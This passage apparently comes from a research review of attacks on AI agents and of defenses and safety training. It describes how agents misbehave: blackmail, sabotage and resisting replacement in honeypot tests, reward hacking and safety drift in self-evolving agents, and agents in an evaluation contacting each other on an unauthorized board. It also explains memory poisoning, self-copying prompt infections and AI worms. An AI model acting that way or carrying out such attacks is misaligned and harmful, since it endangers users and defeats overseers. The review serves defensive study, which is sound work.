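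Dash and colleagues tested hostile text in web pages as well as emails and files, and compared two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running the same model. The text entered OpenClaw's memory in 34 percent of tests on average and Hermes's in 67 percent. Once in memory, it affected a related request in a later session 17 percent of the time for OpenClaw and 65 percent for Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent against OpenClaw and 43 percent against Hermes.

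The model was the same, so the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the agent calls a search tool. In the web tests, the researchers put the page's text directly into the context instead of having the agents browse. They labeled the text as untrusted external data, but the agents still saved some of it.

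### Following one text through later sessions

Most of these tests check a single later request, but *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) joined tasks from AgentDojo into sequences of up to 60 sessions. It added hostile text to one tool result in the first session, and the agent then continued with ordinary work. In one version, the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations.

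The table shows that version's results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. The last column applies the persistence formula with S = 21, the average number of later sessions. In the formula, w is the first column of figures, and q is the third column divided by the first.

| Memory system | Text stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that followed it | Sequences with at least one effect | Formula's prediction |
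|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.6% | 38.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% | 63% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 5.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% | 28% |
| Letta | 96.0% | 7.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 47.6% | 19.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% | 33% |
| Memora | 96.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% | 45.2% | 67% |

For Memora, hostile text that affected about one later task in 19 still affected almost half of the sequences. But the formula overestimates the risk for every system with any effects, probably because effects cluster, as failures do when only some environments are dangerous. A sequence with many tasks related to the attacker's goal may have several effects, while another has none. The sequences also differ in length, but even the most uneven possible mix of lengths would give a prediction of about 40 percent for A-MEM.

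q also changes over time. In sequences without the earlier conversations, effects became rarer in later sessions for four of the five systems. Letta's rate stayed at about 15 percent, probably because it always keeps part of its memory in the context. With the earlier conversations included, however, Letta retrieved the text in only 7.9 percent of tasks, down from 55.7 percent, and never followed it. A test that starts with an empty memory can therefore be a very poor guide to how an agent will behave after months of use.

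### Drift from an agent's own memories

An agent's notes can also change its behavior when nobody has planted anything in them. *Self-evolving agents* store records of their past work and use them to improve. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) studies *memory misevolution*, a harmful drift in behavior that can arise when an agent saves runs that received good feedback and later uses them as guides for similar tasks.

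Good feedback doesn't always reflect good behavior, so an agent that learns from it can get worse. Suppose a customer-service agent breaks its refund rules in 20 percent of cases, and customers rate 90 percent of those cases highly, compared with 60 percent of the rest. If the agent saves only the highly rated cases, 27 percent of its saved cases will be violations. If it then breaks the rules at that rate and repeats the process, the odds of a violation grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 each round. Violations would reach about two thirds of cases after five rounds and 94 percent after ten, even though every note in the agent's memory is accurate. These numbers are invented, and a real agent wouldn't copy its memory so exactly.

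*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) looked for such drift in working systems. One experiment tested how a coding agent responded to requests for harmful code, first without memory and then with strategies drawn from its earlier work. The researchers found that agents' safety training could weaken as they accumulated experience. They also observed *reward hacking*, in which an agent pursues good feedback at the expense of the task's real purpose.

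The change was gradual in the refund example, but in one service scenario safety stayed stable and then suddenly collapsed at round 60. The researchers suggest that particular incidents in an agent's experience can trigger such a collapse.

Accurate notes can also cause problems. Pulipaka and colleagues cite earlier work in which stored facts about a user influenced unrelated conversations or made the assistant too ready to agree with the user.

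### Defenses

Reviewing notes before the agent saves them lowers the share of hostile texts that enter memory. Torres and colleagues built a defense called AM-Sentry that does this. In its strictest version, a model scores each proposed note on seven points, including its source and whether it could change the agent's behavior. Ordinary code then applies thresholds to the scores, and a second model checks whether hostile text has misled the first. With three of the four models, this version cut the share of hostile texts saved to an average of 15 percent. With the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, it still let through 77 percent.

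Adding a second check when the agent retrieves a note lowered the overall attack success rate to below 12 percent for the three stronger models and to 20 percent for Llama. In A-MEM, the agent's answers matched the reference answers slightly less well, with scores usually falling by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the attackers didn't know about AM-Sentry, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks defeated many defenses that had looked just as strong.

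Existing injection filters are a weaker form of review because they look for commands. Dash and colleagues tested four filters, and the best, PromptArmor, caught 68 percent of the hostile texts while flagging 1 percent of harmless ones. It detected 84 percent of hostile texts with recognizable attack patterns but only 42.5 percent of those that looked like ordinary facts, past experiences or procedures.

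Source labels are meant to preserve the information that summarizing removes. Pulipaka and colleagues put markers around outside text and told the model not to form memories from it. They compared this with an automatically refined system prompt warning without markers. The table shows how often models that managed their own memory saved false memories about preferences and beliefs. In the last two columns, the attacker adapted the text to the defense.

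| Model | No defense | Source markers | Refined warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 84.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 3.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 67.4% | 25.2% |

Both defenses worked well on Sonnet and Gemini, but neither worked on every model. Markers almost completely protected GPT-5.5 and did little for GPT-5.4, so a developer would need to repeat the test after changing models.

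These markers help only when the agent decides what to save. A label saved with the note could also help the agent decide later whether to trust it. AM-Sentry's retrieval check can use such labels, but Torres and colleagues measured the check as a whole, so the labels' contribution is unclear. Dash and colleagues recommend recording the origin of every note and isolating untrusted sources, but tested neither.

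Expiry limits S. In the earlier example, deleting notes after ten sessions would reduce the risk from 19.9 to 8.0 percent. That figure holds only if deleting the original note removes the text, but agents can make copies. An agent that follows a hostile instruction may record what it did in a new note that repeats the instruction. Yang and colleagues traced the sources of retrieved text in shorter sequences with refined attacks. For A-MEM, 13 percent of the tasks that retrieved hostile text got it only from later copies, and another 50 percent got it from both the original and copies. An expiry rule would have to track those copies too, because otherwise each copy would start a new expiry period.

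Keeping memories in separate stores limits which users and tasks a bad note can affect. Giving each user a separate memory would block MINJA in its basic form. Separating one user's memory by type of work would probably help less. When Yang and colleagues mixed email, travel, banking and messaging tasks, hostile text aimed at one kind of work also affected the others in four of the five memory systems, but less often than it affected its target. Separate stores would therefore not prevent most of the effects, which would occur within the store that held the text.

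## Experiments on messages passed between agents

An agent that has read hostile text can also pass it to other agents. Developers often divide a job so that one agent searches the web, another writes code, and an orchestrator assigns the tasks and combines the results. The coding agent may never open a web page, but it reads what the search agent wrote about the pages it visited.

### Why an agent's message is a distinct input

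A message from another agent is fluent and on topic because a language model wrote it for the task at hand, whereas a command planted on a web page often looks out of place. The receiving agent also has a reason to act on the message, since agents can't divide work unless they accept one another's requests and results.

A message between agents, like a note saved to memory, may include text that the sender read elsewhere, without naming the source. For example, if a subagent reads a web page that tells visitors to turn off their firewall before installing a program, the orchestrator may receive this as the subagent's own advice.

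Agent software can make it harder for agents to tell whose instructions they are receiving. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes shared channels where OpenClaw agents act on other agents' messages without distinguishing them from their owner's instructions.

Messages between agents can lead to harm when an agent passes on hostile text, or when an orchestrator splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, so that no agent working on a part sees the whole task. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed more often in a multi-agent system than alone, and task splitting probably contributed to the difference.

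An attacker can also target the coordination between agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) studies web pages and local files that manipulate the information agents use to organize their work. For example, a page could contain a fake error report that calls for another agent to run a script. The user made an ordinary request, but the false report changes which agent acts next and what it does. The paper reports that these attacks worked even where earlier kinds of attack failed against the same models and software.

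### Text that copies itself along a chain

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested whether hostile text could reach agents that never see outside content. They built chains in which the first agent read an email, a PDF or a web page, and later agents planned, summarized, edited and wrote the answer. The planted text instructed each agent to drop its task, carry out the attacker's instructions and repeat the whole text to the next agent. The last agent did not repeat the text, so the user saw only the result, such as a malicious link.

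A comparison version of the text instructed the first agent to pass on a command but not to copy the full text. When every agent could read the entire message history, the self-copying version usually worked better for scams, malware and false content. Its advantage was about 14 percent with GPT-4o and 209 percent with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying version's success rate was about 20 percent lower, because one agent that ignored the text could stop it from spreading. The version without copying rarely spread beyond two agents under those conditions.

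Copying also made the attack more complicated. To steal data, one agent had to read the planted text, another had to fetch private records, and a third had to write code to send them out. With full message histories and more than three agents, the version without copying was about 8 percent better at stealing data.

Lee and Tiwari conclude that GPT-4o resists attacks better than GPT-3.5 but is more dangerous once compromised. Their evidence for better resistance is weak. They report that GPT-4o ignored 66 percent of the self-copying attacks and GPT-3.5 ignored 9 percent, but these figures come from a breakdown of why attacks failed, and the attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o overall.

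In a second experiment, 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town talked in random pairs. The researchers overrode one agent's instructions with the hostile text, which could spread to the others only through conversation. It reached all the agents by turn 4.7 in a town of 10 and by turn 6.3 in a town of 20.

The spread of the hostile text depended on the agents' memory. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. GPT-4o gave the text an average importance of 1.9 out of 10. When the text included a line telling the model to rate it 10, the model always did. Without that line, the text died out after about three turns.

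### The email worm

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an equivalent that spreads between email assistants. These assistants search old messages for useful context when they draft new ones. A hostile email tells the assistant to copy the email's instructions into its draft and add private information from other messages. If the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the process can repeat.

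Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, an energy company whose emails are public. They added the hostile email that carries the worm to each employee's collection and had Gemini 1.5 Flash write drafts using 20 retrieved emails. When the assistant wrote replies or expanded drafts, it retrieved the hostile email, copied it exactly and leaked data in about 20 percent of cases. Cohen and colleagues therefore expect the worm to reach one new assistant for every five emails a user sends or receives.

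The main obstacle to the attack was getting the assistant to retrieve the hostile email. After retrieval, the assistant copied the email's text and leaked data more than 90 percent of the time through the first 11 steps of a chain. By step 20, the rate had fallen to between 40 and 80 percent, depending on how many emails the assistant read.

The researchers simulated sending emails, so they didn't test whether real users would send these drafts. Each successful draft ended with a visible list of private information, which anyone who read it before sending would probably notice. The danger is greater if assistants send replies without review. Cohen (2025) reports in *Here Comes the AI Worm*, a later version presented at a security conference, that each compromised assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one in five, compromising 20 assistants would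 take about 100 emails to people whose assistants were still unaffected.

### When hostile text keeps spreading

An outbreak grows if each affected agent affects, on average, more than one other. If an affected agent contacts k unaffected agents, and each takes up the text with probability u, the average number of new cases is

R = k × u

If each compromised agent contacts 4 others and 30 percent of those contacts succeed, R = 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Each round of cases is then 20 percent larger than the last, so one case leads to about six new cases in the tenth round. A defense that cuts uptake to 20 percent still lets some attacks through, but it lowers R to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the outbreak dies out after affecting an average of five agents, including the first.

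R is an average, so chance matters when only a few agents are affected. In the example with R = 1.2, an affected agent has a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) of affecting no others. If contacts are independent, about 60 percent of outbreaks that start with one agent die out even though R is above 1.

For the email worm, k is the number of emails the user sends to people with unaffected assistants before the hostile email is deleted or stops being retrieved. With 20 percent uptake, four such emails give R = 0.8 and six give R = 1.2. Deleting old messages sooner could therefore help as much as making the model more resistant.

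In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) derived a similar condition for agents that exchange pictures. In each round, the agents form random pairs, and one agent in each pair sends a picture from its album and asks a question about it. The other answers and saves the picture. The attacker alters a picture so that agents tend to choose it and then produce harmful text. In a simulation with a million agents, the picture had affected nearly all of them after 27 to 31 rounds.

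Let c be the share of agents carrying the picture, β the chance that a carrier who asks a question passes it on, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round, for instance because newer pictures push it out of the album. Then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The picture dies out if β ≤ 2γ. The 2 appears because an agent asks the question in only half of its conversations. The threshold is the same as before, since a carrier keeps the picture for an average of 1/γ rounds and, early in the outbreak, passes it to R = β/(2γ) others. Above the threshold, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 1/R, which is 17 percent when R = 1.2.

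The million agents had different names and personalities but all used the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so a picture that worked on one was likely to work on the rest. Gu and colleagues left open how to design a practical defense that meets the condition.

### Tests on agents from 2026

AgentWorm applied these ideas to OpenClaw. An agent that follows the hostile text adds instructions to its own configuration file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. The new instructions make the agent run the attacker's command and send the hostile text to other agents. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of delivering the text: a link to a web page, a recommended skill file and a direct message. They ran 2,250 trials on isolated machines, with up to three attempts in each trial. They tested five models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

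| Model | Saved the text | Ran the command | Passed the text on | Did all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Repeated attempts helped the attacker. On the first attempt alone, the full attack succeeded 22 percent of the time against Kimi and 54 percent against DeepSeek. Skill files worked best, succeeding 82 percent of the time across the models, compared with 55 percent for direct messages and 51 percent for links.

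The researchers also followed 90 chains for up to five steps. Attacks through skill files lasted an average of 4.8 steps, and attacks through direct messages lasted 3.0. Each agent rewrote the direct messages slightly and the wording lost force, so an order from a coordinator could end up as a suggestion from a peer.

Zhang and colleagues then projected an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, assuming each affected agent contacts five others per cycle. Multiplying five by the rates in the last column gives 2.0 to 4.2 new cases per affected agent per cycle early in the outbreak. But an agent can spread the text without running the command, so the "passed the text on" column is a better measure of uptake. For Kimi, it gives 2.75 new cases instead of 2.0. In the projection, most agents become affected even if owners clean up 5 percent of cases each cycle. Nobody has observed such an outbreak,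 and the result depends heavily on the assumed number of contacts. With one contact per cycle and half the cases cleaned up, the projected outbreak dies out.

Tests of defenses on four of the models showed that preventing harm and preventing spread are different goals:

- The strongest written warning cut the full attack's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. With five contacts, that still allows 1.85 new cases per cycle.
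- Blocking most shell commands stopped the attacker's command every time, but agents still passed on the text in 70 percent of trials, compared with 76 percent without the block.
- Running the agent's tools in a sandbox that discarded changes to its files stopped the attack completely, because the text never reached the real configuration file.

None of the 50 backup and active configurations the researchers found on GitHub used the command block or the sandbox. People who publish their settings may not be typical users, but the result suggests few owners turn on the protection that works best.

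*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 attack routes on a system of six agents. Four changes to the system's architecture cut the attacks' success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent.

### Where the spread condition breaks down

The simple formula assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts, but an orchestrator may have many more than the agents it directs. Suppose 90 agents have 2 contacts each and 10 orchestrators have 22 each. The average is 4, so 10 percent uptake seems to give a safe R of 0.4. But 220 of the 400 contacts belong to orchestrators, so a message sent along a random link reaches an orchestrator 55 percent of the time. An agent reached this way has 13 contacts on average, 12 of them besides the sender. R is therefore 12 × 0.1 = 1.2, which is high enough for the text to spread. Protecting the orchestrators would limit the spread far more than protecting the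 same number of other agents.

Other assumptions can make the formula too pessimistic. Agents in a small team keep contacting the same few agents, so an outbreak soon runs out of new ones to infect. People may notice strange messages and shut the system down. Models also differ in how readily they take up a message, although mixing agent programs doesn't reliably stop the spread. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that spreads between different programs through files the agents save and later reload, without any human action.

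Designers also don't always know which agents are in contact. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged messages on an unauthorized message board. In a team of five agents, R hardly matters, because one message to the agent with access to the company's bank account may be enough to cause harm.

### When a second agent catches the error

Messages between agents can also prevent harm if one agent checks another's work. Suppose an agent acts on 10 percent of hostile texts, and a checker misses 10 percent of hostile texts. If their mistakes are independent, 1 percent of the texts get past both. If the same texts mislead both, 10 percent still get through.

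Checking works well when the checker knows what to look for. Ding and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether desktop agents had caused harm in 250 tasks, using a human-written description of the harmful actions for each task. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human experts was 0.95 on runs by Sonnet 4.5 alone and 0.86 on runs by the multi-agent system. GPT-4o is older than Sonnet 4.5, so a checker need not be the stronger model. However, GPT-4o judged the runs after any harm had occurred, and a checker in ordinary use wouldn't have a description of the harm beforehand.

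A model that misses a problem in one form may catch it in another. In AgentWorm, Kimi often saved the hostile instructions but refused to run the resulting command in the next session. A direct request to run a suspicious program is easier to recognize as hostile than a request to update a configuration file.

Software can check for copying without understanding the text. Because a worm has to copy itself, Cohen and colleagues built a filter that compares what an assistant reads with what it writes. The filter caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless cases. It would probably work less well against AgentWorm's links and skill recommendations, because an agent can spread those without repeating the hostile text.

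Lee and Tiwari labeled messages from other agents to tell the receiving agent who wrote them, but this reduced attack success by only 5 percent. Inserting a special symbol throughout the messages worked at first, but an attack the researchers adapted to it succeeded 76 percent of the time. Using the label and symbol together stopped every attack they tried. They wrote these attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might still succeed.

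A checker is least useful when it shares the weaknesses of the agent it checks. In the desktop tests, using Sonnet 4.5 as both orchestrator and operator still led to harm in about nine tasks out of ten. Different models can also share a weakness. In AgentWorm, direct messages succeeded 39 percent of the time against each of GLM-5 and Nemotron, while skill files succeeded 90 and 87 percent of the time, respectively. If one of these models checked the other, and their mistakes were independent within each type of attack, both would fail for about 15 percent of direct messages but 78 percent of skill files. A model might catch more attacks when asked to review a skill file than when asked to install it, so the true figures could be lower. A rule barring skill files from changing an agent's configuration would not depend on either model's judgment.

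## Experiments on whether safety training carries over to agents

Most of the experiments above tested models without training them further. Training experiments change what a model learns and then measure how it acts with tools, so they can show which lessons carry over from one setting to another. Developers can't write a training example for every web page or error message an agent might read, but they can cover as many kinds of situation as possible or try to teach principles that the model will also apply in new situations.

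### Why chat training left a gap

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in the fictional company scenario. They considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's training in good behavior had accidentally rewarded such acts.
- Training for other purposes, such as building skills, had harmful side effects.
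- The safety training had gaps, and in situations it didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in *pretraining*, its original training on text.

They concluded that the third explanation was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's training data on good behavior was ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools. Such data had worked for earlier models, which people used mostly for chat.

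Pretraining text includes many science fiction stories about badly behaved AIs. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the test as the opening of such a story and continued it in character. Two results fit this idea. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about well-behaved AIs, followed by ordinary chats. This model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

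The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Misbehavior kept falling during reinforcement learning, whereas faulty rewards should have made it worse. But that experiment used a small model and only training tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it provides little evidence about the side effects of training for coding or other skills. Fixing the problem with better examples also doesn't prove what caused it, because those examples could counteract misbehavior that had a different cause.

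### Training on similar scenarios and on advice

Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehavior with *honeypot evaluations*, staged scenarios that offer the model a tempting but wrong option. In the three they used, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22 percent of the time on average.

To train the model on similar scenarios, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Training on these lowered the rate only to 15 percent. Selecting transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse. The researchers think the reward model was also poor at judging conduct in these scenarios, so the gap in the chat data may have affected it as well as the model being trained.

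The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The model had behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new set. These explanations appeared in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's extended thinking.

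| Training data | Tokens | Harmful option taken |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behavior with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Chats giving ethical advice | 3 million | 1% |

In the last dataset, a user faces a dilemma and asks the model for advice, so the model's own conduct is not tested. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be able to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to choose a limit, explains why the people who run the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Although the model has no tools and nothing to gain in these conversations, training on them improved its behavior in scenarios where it had tools and something to gain.

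To make the dataset, Claude wrote dilemmas based on sections of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. It improved the dilemmas, answered them, and rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without the final rewrite, the rate of misbehavior after training was 19 percent instead of 1 percent. The rewrite changed only the answers, so a wider range of situations can't explain the improvement.

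The advice data also generalized better than either size of the scenario dataset. It produced a better overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of bad behavior. Anthropic had seen a similar problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the staged scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in other ways, so the controlled comparison is better evidence. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore make the test less useful, because the score improves more than the model's general behavior does.

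### Adding tools that the model doesn't need

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues started with training chats in which a user makes a harmful request or tries to get around the model's safeguards. They added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to some of these chats but left the requests unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, and the model was always talking to a person.

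Including these chats made scores on the honeypot evaluations improve faster during training. The researchers call the gain small but significant in their results, though they write in their introduction that misbehavior fell "substantially". They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed. The tools could plausibly have helped, because Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refuse less often when tools are merely visible to them, and practice at refusing with tools in view could weaken that effect.

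All of these results come from Anthropic, which used its own models and mostly its own tests. Most of the experiments used Sonnet and Haiku models, which are smaller than Opus. Anthropic applied the methods to every production model from Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements, but it has no systematic evidence about how they work at larger scales. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the honeypot evaluations, but these cover only a few kinds of misconduct and can't rule out others. They also test whether a model will choose to do harm, not whether it can recognize a planted instruction.

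### Explaining the rules before giving examples

A few examples of good behavior can fit many different principles. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* by training two copies of a small Llama model on the same chats, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. After the chat training, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

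Li and colleagues applied *midtraining*, a training stage between pretraining and *fine-tuning*, to agent safety. They trained models on documents about a *model spec*, a description of how a model should behave. Their spec explained, for instance, why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. They then fine-tuned the models only on example conversations in which the user wrote one message and the model replied.

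In the test, the models acted as email agents that discover they may be replaced and can prevent it by doing harm. Training on both the documents and the chats lowered the rate of misbehavior from 68 to 5 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent for Qwen3-32B. Training on the chats alone, even with written reasoning in the answers, lowered the rates only to 48 and 14 percent, respectively. Training on the documents alone also reduced misbehavior much less than the combination did.

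Training on chat data therefore improved behavior in a long task with tools, even though the training included no such tasks. But the spec was about self-preservation and pursuing goals at any cost, and the tests measured the same two things, so the moral problem was not new to the models.

Kutasov and colleagues also used fictional stories and documents about Claude's constitution. These lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the documents' benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks. Three of Li's co-authors also worked on "Teaching Claude Why", so the two projects aren't independent.

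A team at Google DeepMind ran a more independent check, adapting both methods to Gemini 3 Flash and testing the model in four settings unlike the training data, two of which involved tools. Fine-tuning on single-turn advice chats improved the results on all four tests, by amounts the team calls mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of them, but the team spent many weeks getting it to work, and early versions often damaged the model's abilities. Some models could list the desired traits before they reliably acted on them. The team published this as an informal research update, which is weaker evidence than a full paper, but it suggests that the benefit of advice chats isn't limited to Claude.

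### Whether safety survives later training

Developers often keep training a model for other purposes after its safety training. Earlier studies of chat models found that this could easily weaken refusals, even when the new data was harmless. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested whether further training on legitimate requests has the same effect on agents.

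Plaut used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user for the amount.

All 19 open-weight models that Plaut tested without further training usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. On a safety scale from 0 to 3, one of the two judge models gave them scores between 1.2 and 1.8, and gave GPT-5 a 2.6. The four models Plaut chose for the main experiment had all received safety training from their developers, but this training had not made them careful with tools.

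Plaut trained these four models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, first for safety on half of the ToolEmu tasks and then for helpfulness. The tests used the other half. If S is the safety score after a given course of training, the share of the safety gain that survived is

persistence = (S_safety, then helpfulness − S_helpfulness only) / (S_safety only − S_helpfulness only)

A value of 1 means that the model kept all of its safety gain after helpfulness training, and 0 means that it lost the whole gain. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, it erased nearly all the gains in helpfulness.

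One possible explanation is that Plaut's helpfulness training was ineffective. Plaut doubts this but hasn't ruled it out, and it would also fit the result for the opposite order. The safer models were also consistently less helpful. Training on both goals together didn't produce an agent that did well on both, although GPT-5.1's results showed that an agent could. The safety training already used agent tasks, so the experiment shows that safe behavior can last, but not that it carries over from chat.

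In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found similar persistence in a computer-use agent. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 ordinary tasks, 460 tasks in which the agent avoided a danger and finished the job, and 81 refusals of openly harmful requests and of tasks with no safe way to finish. The table compares versions that received the same number of training steps. The last column gives the share of OS-BLIND tasks (the innocent-sounding requests from Ding and colleagues) in which the agent avoided the harm.

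| Training examples | Ordinary OSWorld tasks completed | Harm avoided on OS-BLIND |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and avoided dangers | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The original model avoided harm in 5 percent of cases, and learning to complete tasks barely improved that rate. The 81 refusals account for most of the later improvement. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks then raised task completion to 54.2 percent and lowered harm avoidance only slightly, to 64.3 percent.

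A few refusal examples had a surprisingly large effect, given that most of the requests sound harmless. Examples of avoided dangers helped much less, even though they included phishing pages and pop-ups, which also appear in OS-BLIND. Kang and colleagues argue that the model could already refuse and needed examples of when to stop. However, their measure counts any run without the harm as a success, even if the agent refused a task it could have finished safely or failed by accident. Replacing the examples of avoided dangers with more refusals left harm avoidance at 66.7 percent but cut ordinary task completion to 43.2 percent. Agents therefore seem to need examples of continuing safely as well as stopping.

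### New tools and new kinds of attack

Safety that carries over to new tools may still fail against a new kind of attack. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested a defense called ReDiR on both new tools and new attacks. In these attacks, the user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. For example, the user asks for one function that returns the text of a delete command and another that returns the location of the computer's entire file system, then tells the agent to combine the two and run the result.

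ReDiR uses the model's existing ability to refuse. Dai and colleagues stated the whole harmful aim in one request and saved the model's safe response. They then trained a small add-on to make the model give that response when the aim was spread over several messages. Before each action, the add-on reads the conversation so far and gives the model a compressed signal about its risk. The rest of the model stays the same.

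The training used 55 tasks involving files. The researchers then tested ReDiR on 295 tasks with eight other kinds of tool, including databases, online shops and a code-hosting site. They also tested it against the planted text in AgentDojo. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Eight new kinds of tool, without ReDiR | With ReDiR | AgentDojo, without ReDiR | With ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
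| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 0% | 17.1% | 11.8% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 6.8% | 4.1% | 3.5% |

The defense carried over very well to new tools, but those tests all used the same ways of splitting up a request. When the attacker was an outsider rather than the user, the improvement was much smaller. ReDiR also teaches refusal, which is the wrong response to most planted text.

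ReDiR caused no unnecessary refusals in 50 harmless tasks, though with a sample that small the true rate could be almost 6 percent. Dai and colleagues tried to weaken the defense by adding up to eight harmless requests before the harmful one, but this made little difference. They didn't test ReDiR against an attacker who revises the wording after each failure, a test Nasr and colleagues ran on other defenses.

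### When a larger set of attacks trains a weaker defense

Developers often make agents more resistant to planted text by collecting successful attacks and training the agents to withstand them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, found that a larger collection of attacks can produce a weaker defense. They used two automated attack programs against Qwen3-4B on 560 training tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69 percent of the tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and collected 4,282.

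The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attack methods on 40 AgentDojo tasks. When they trained the copies with reinforcement learning, the most successful attack hijacked the PISmith copy in 47.5 percent of tasks and the RL-Hammer copy in 27.5 percent. They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with a second training method, in which the model imitates recorded examples. The table gives the number of tasks the most successful attack hijacked in each case.

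| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer attacks | Trained on PISmith attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differ by only one or two tasks. For Llama, the collections were also nearly the same size (1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer). The main result therefore depends mostly on a difference of eight tasks with one small model. If the two copies were equally resistant, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the tasks were also unusually hard. The researchers had picked tasks on which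 simple attacks already worked against the unprotected Qwen model.

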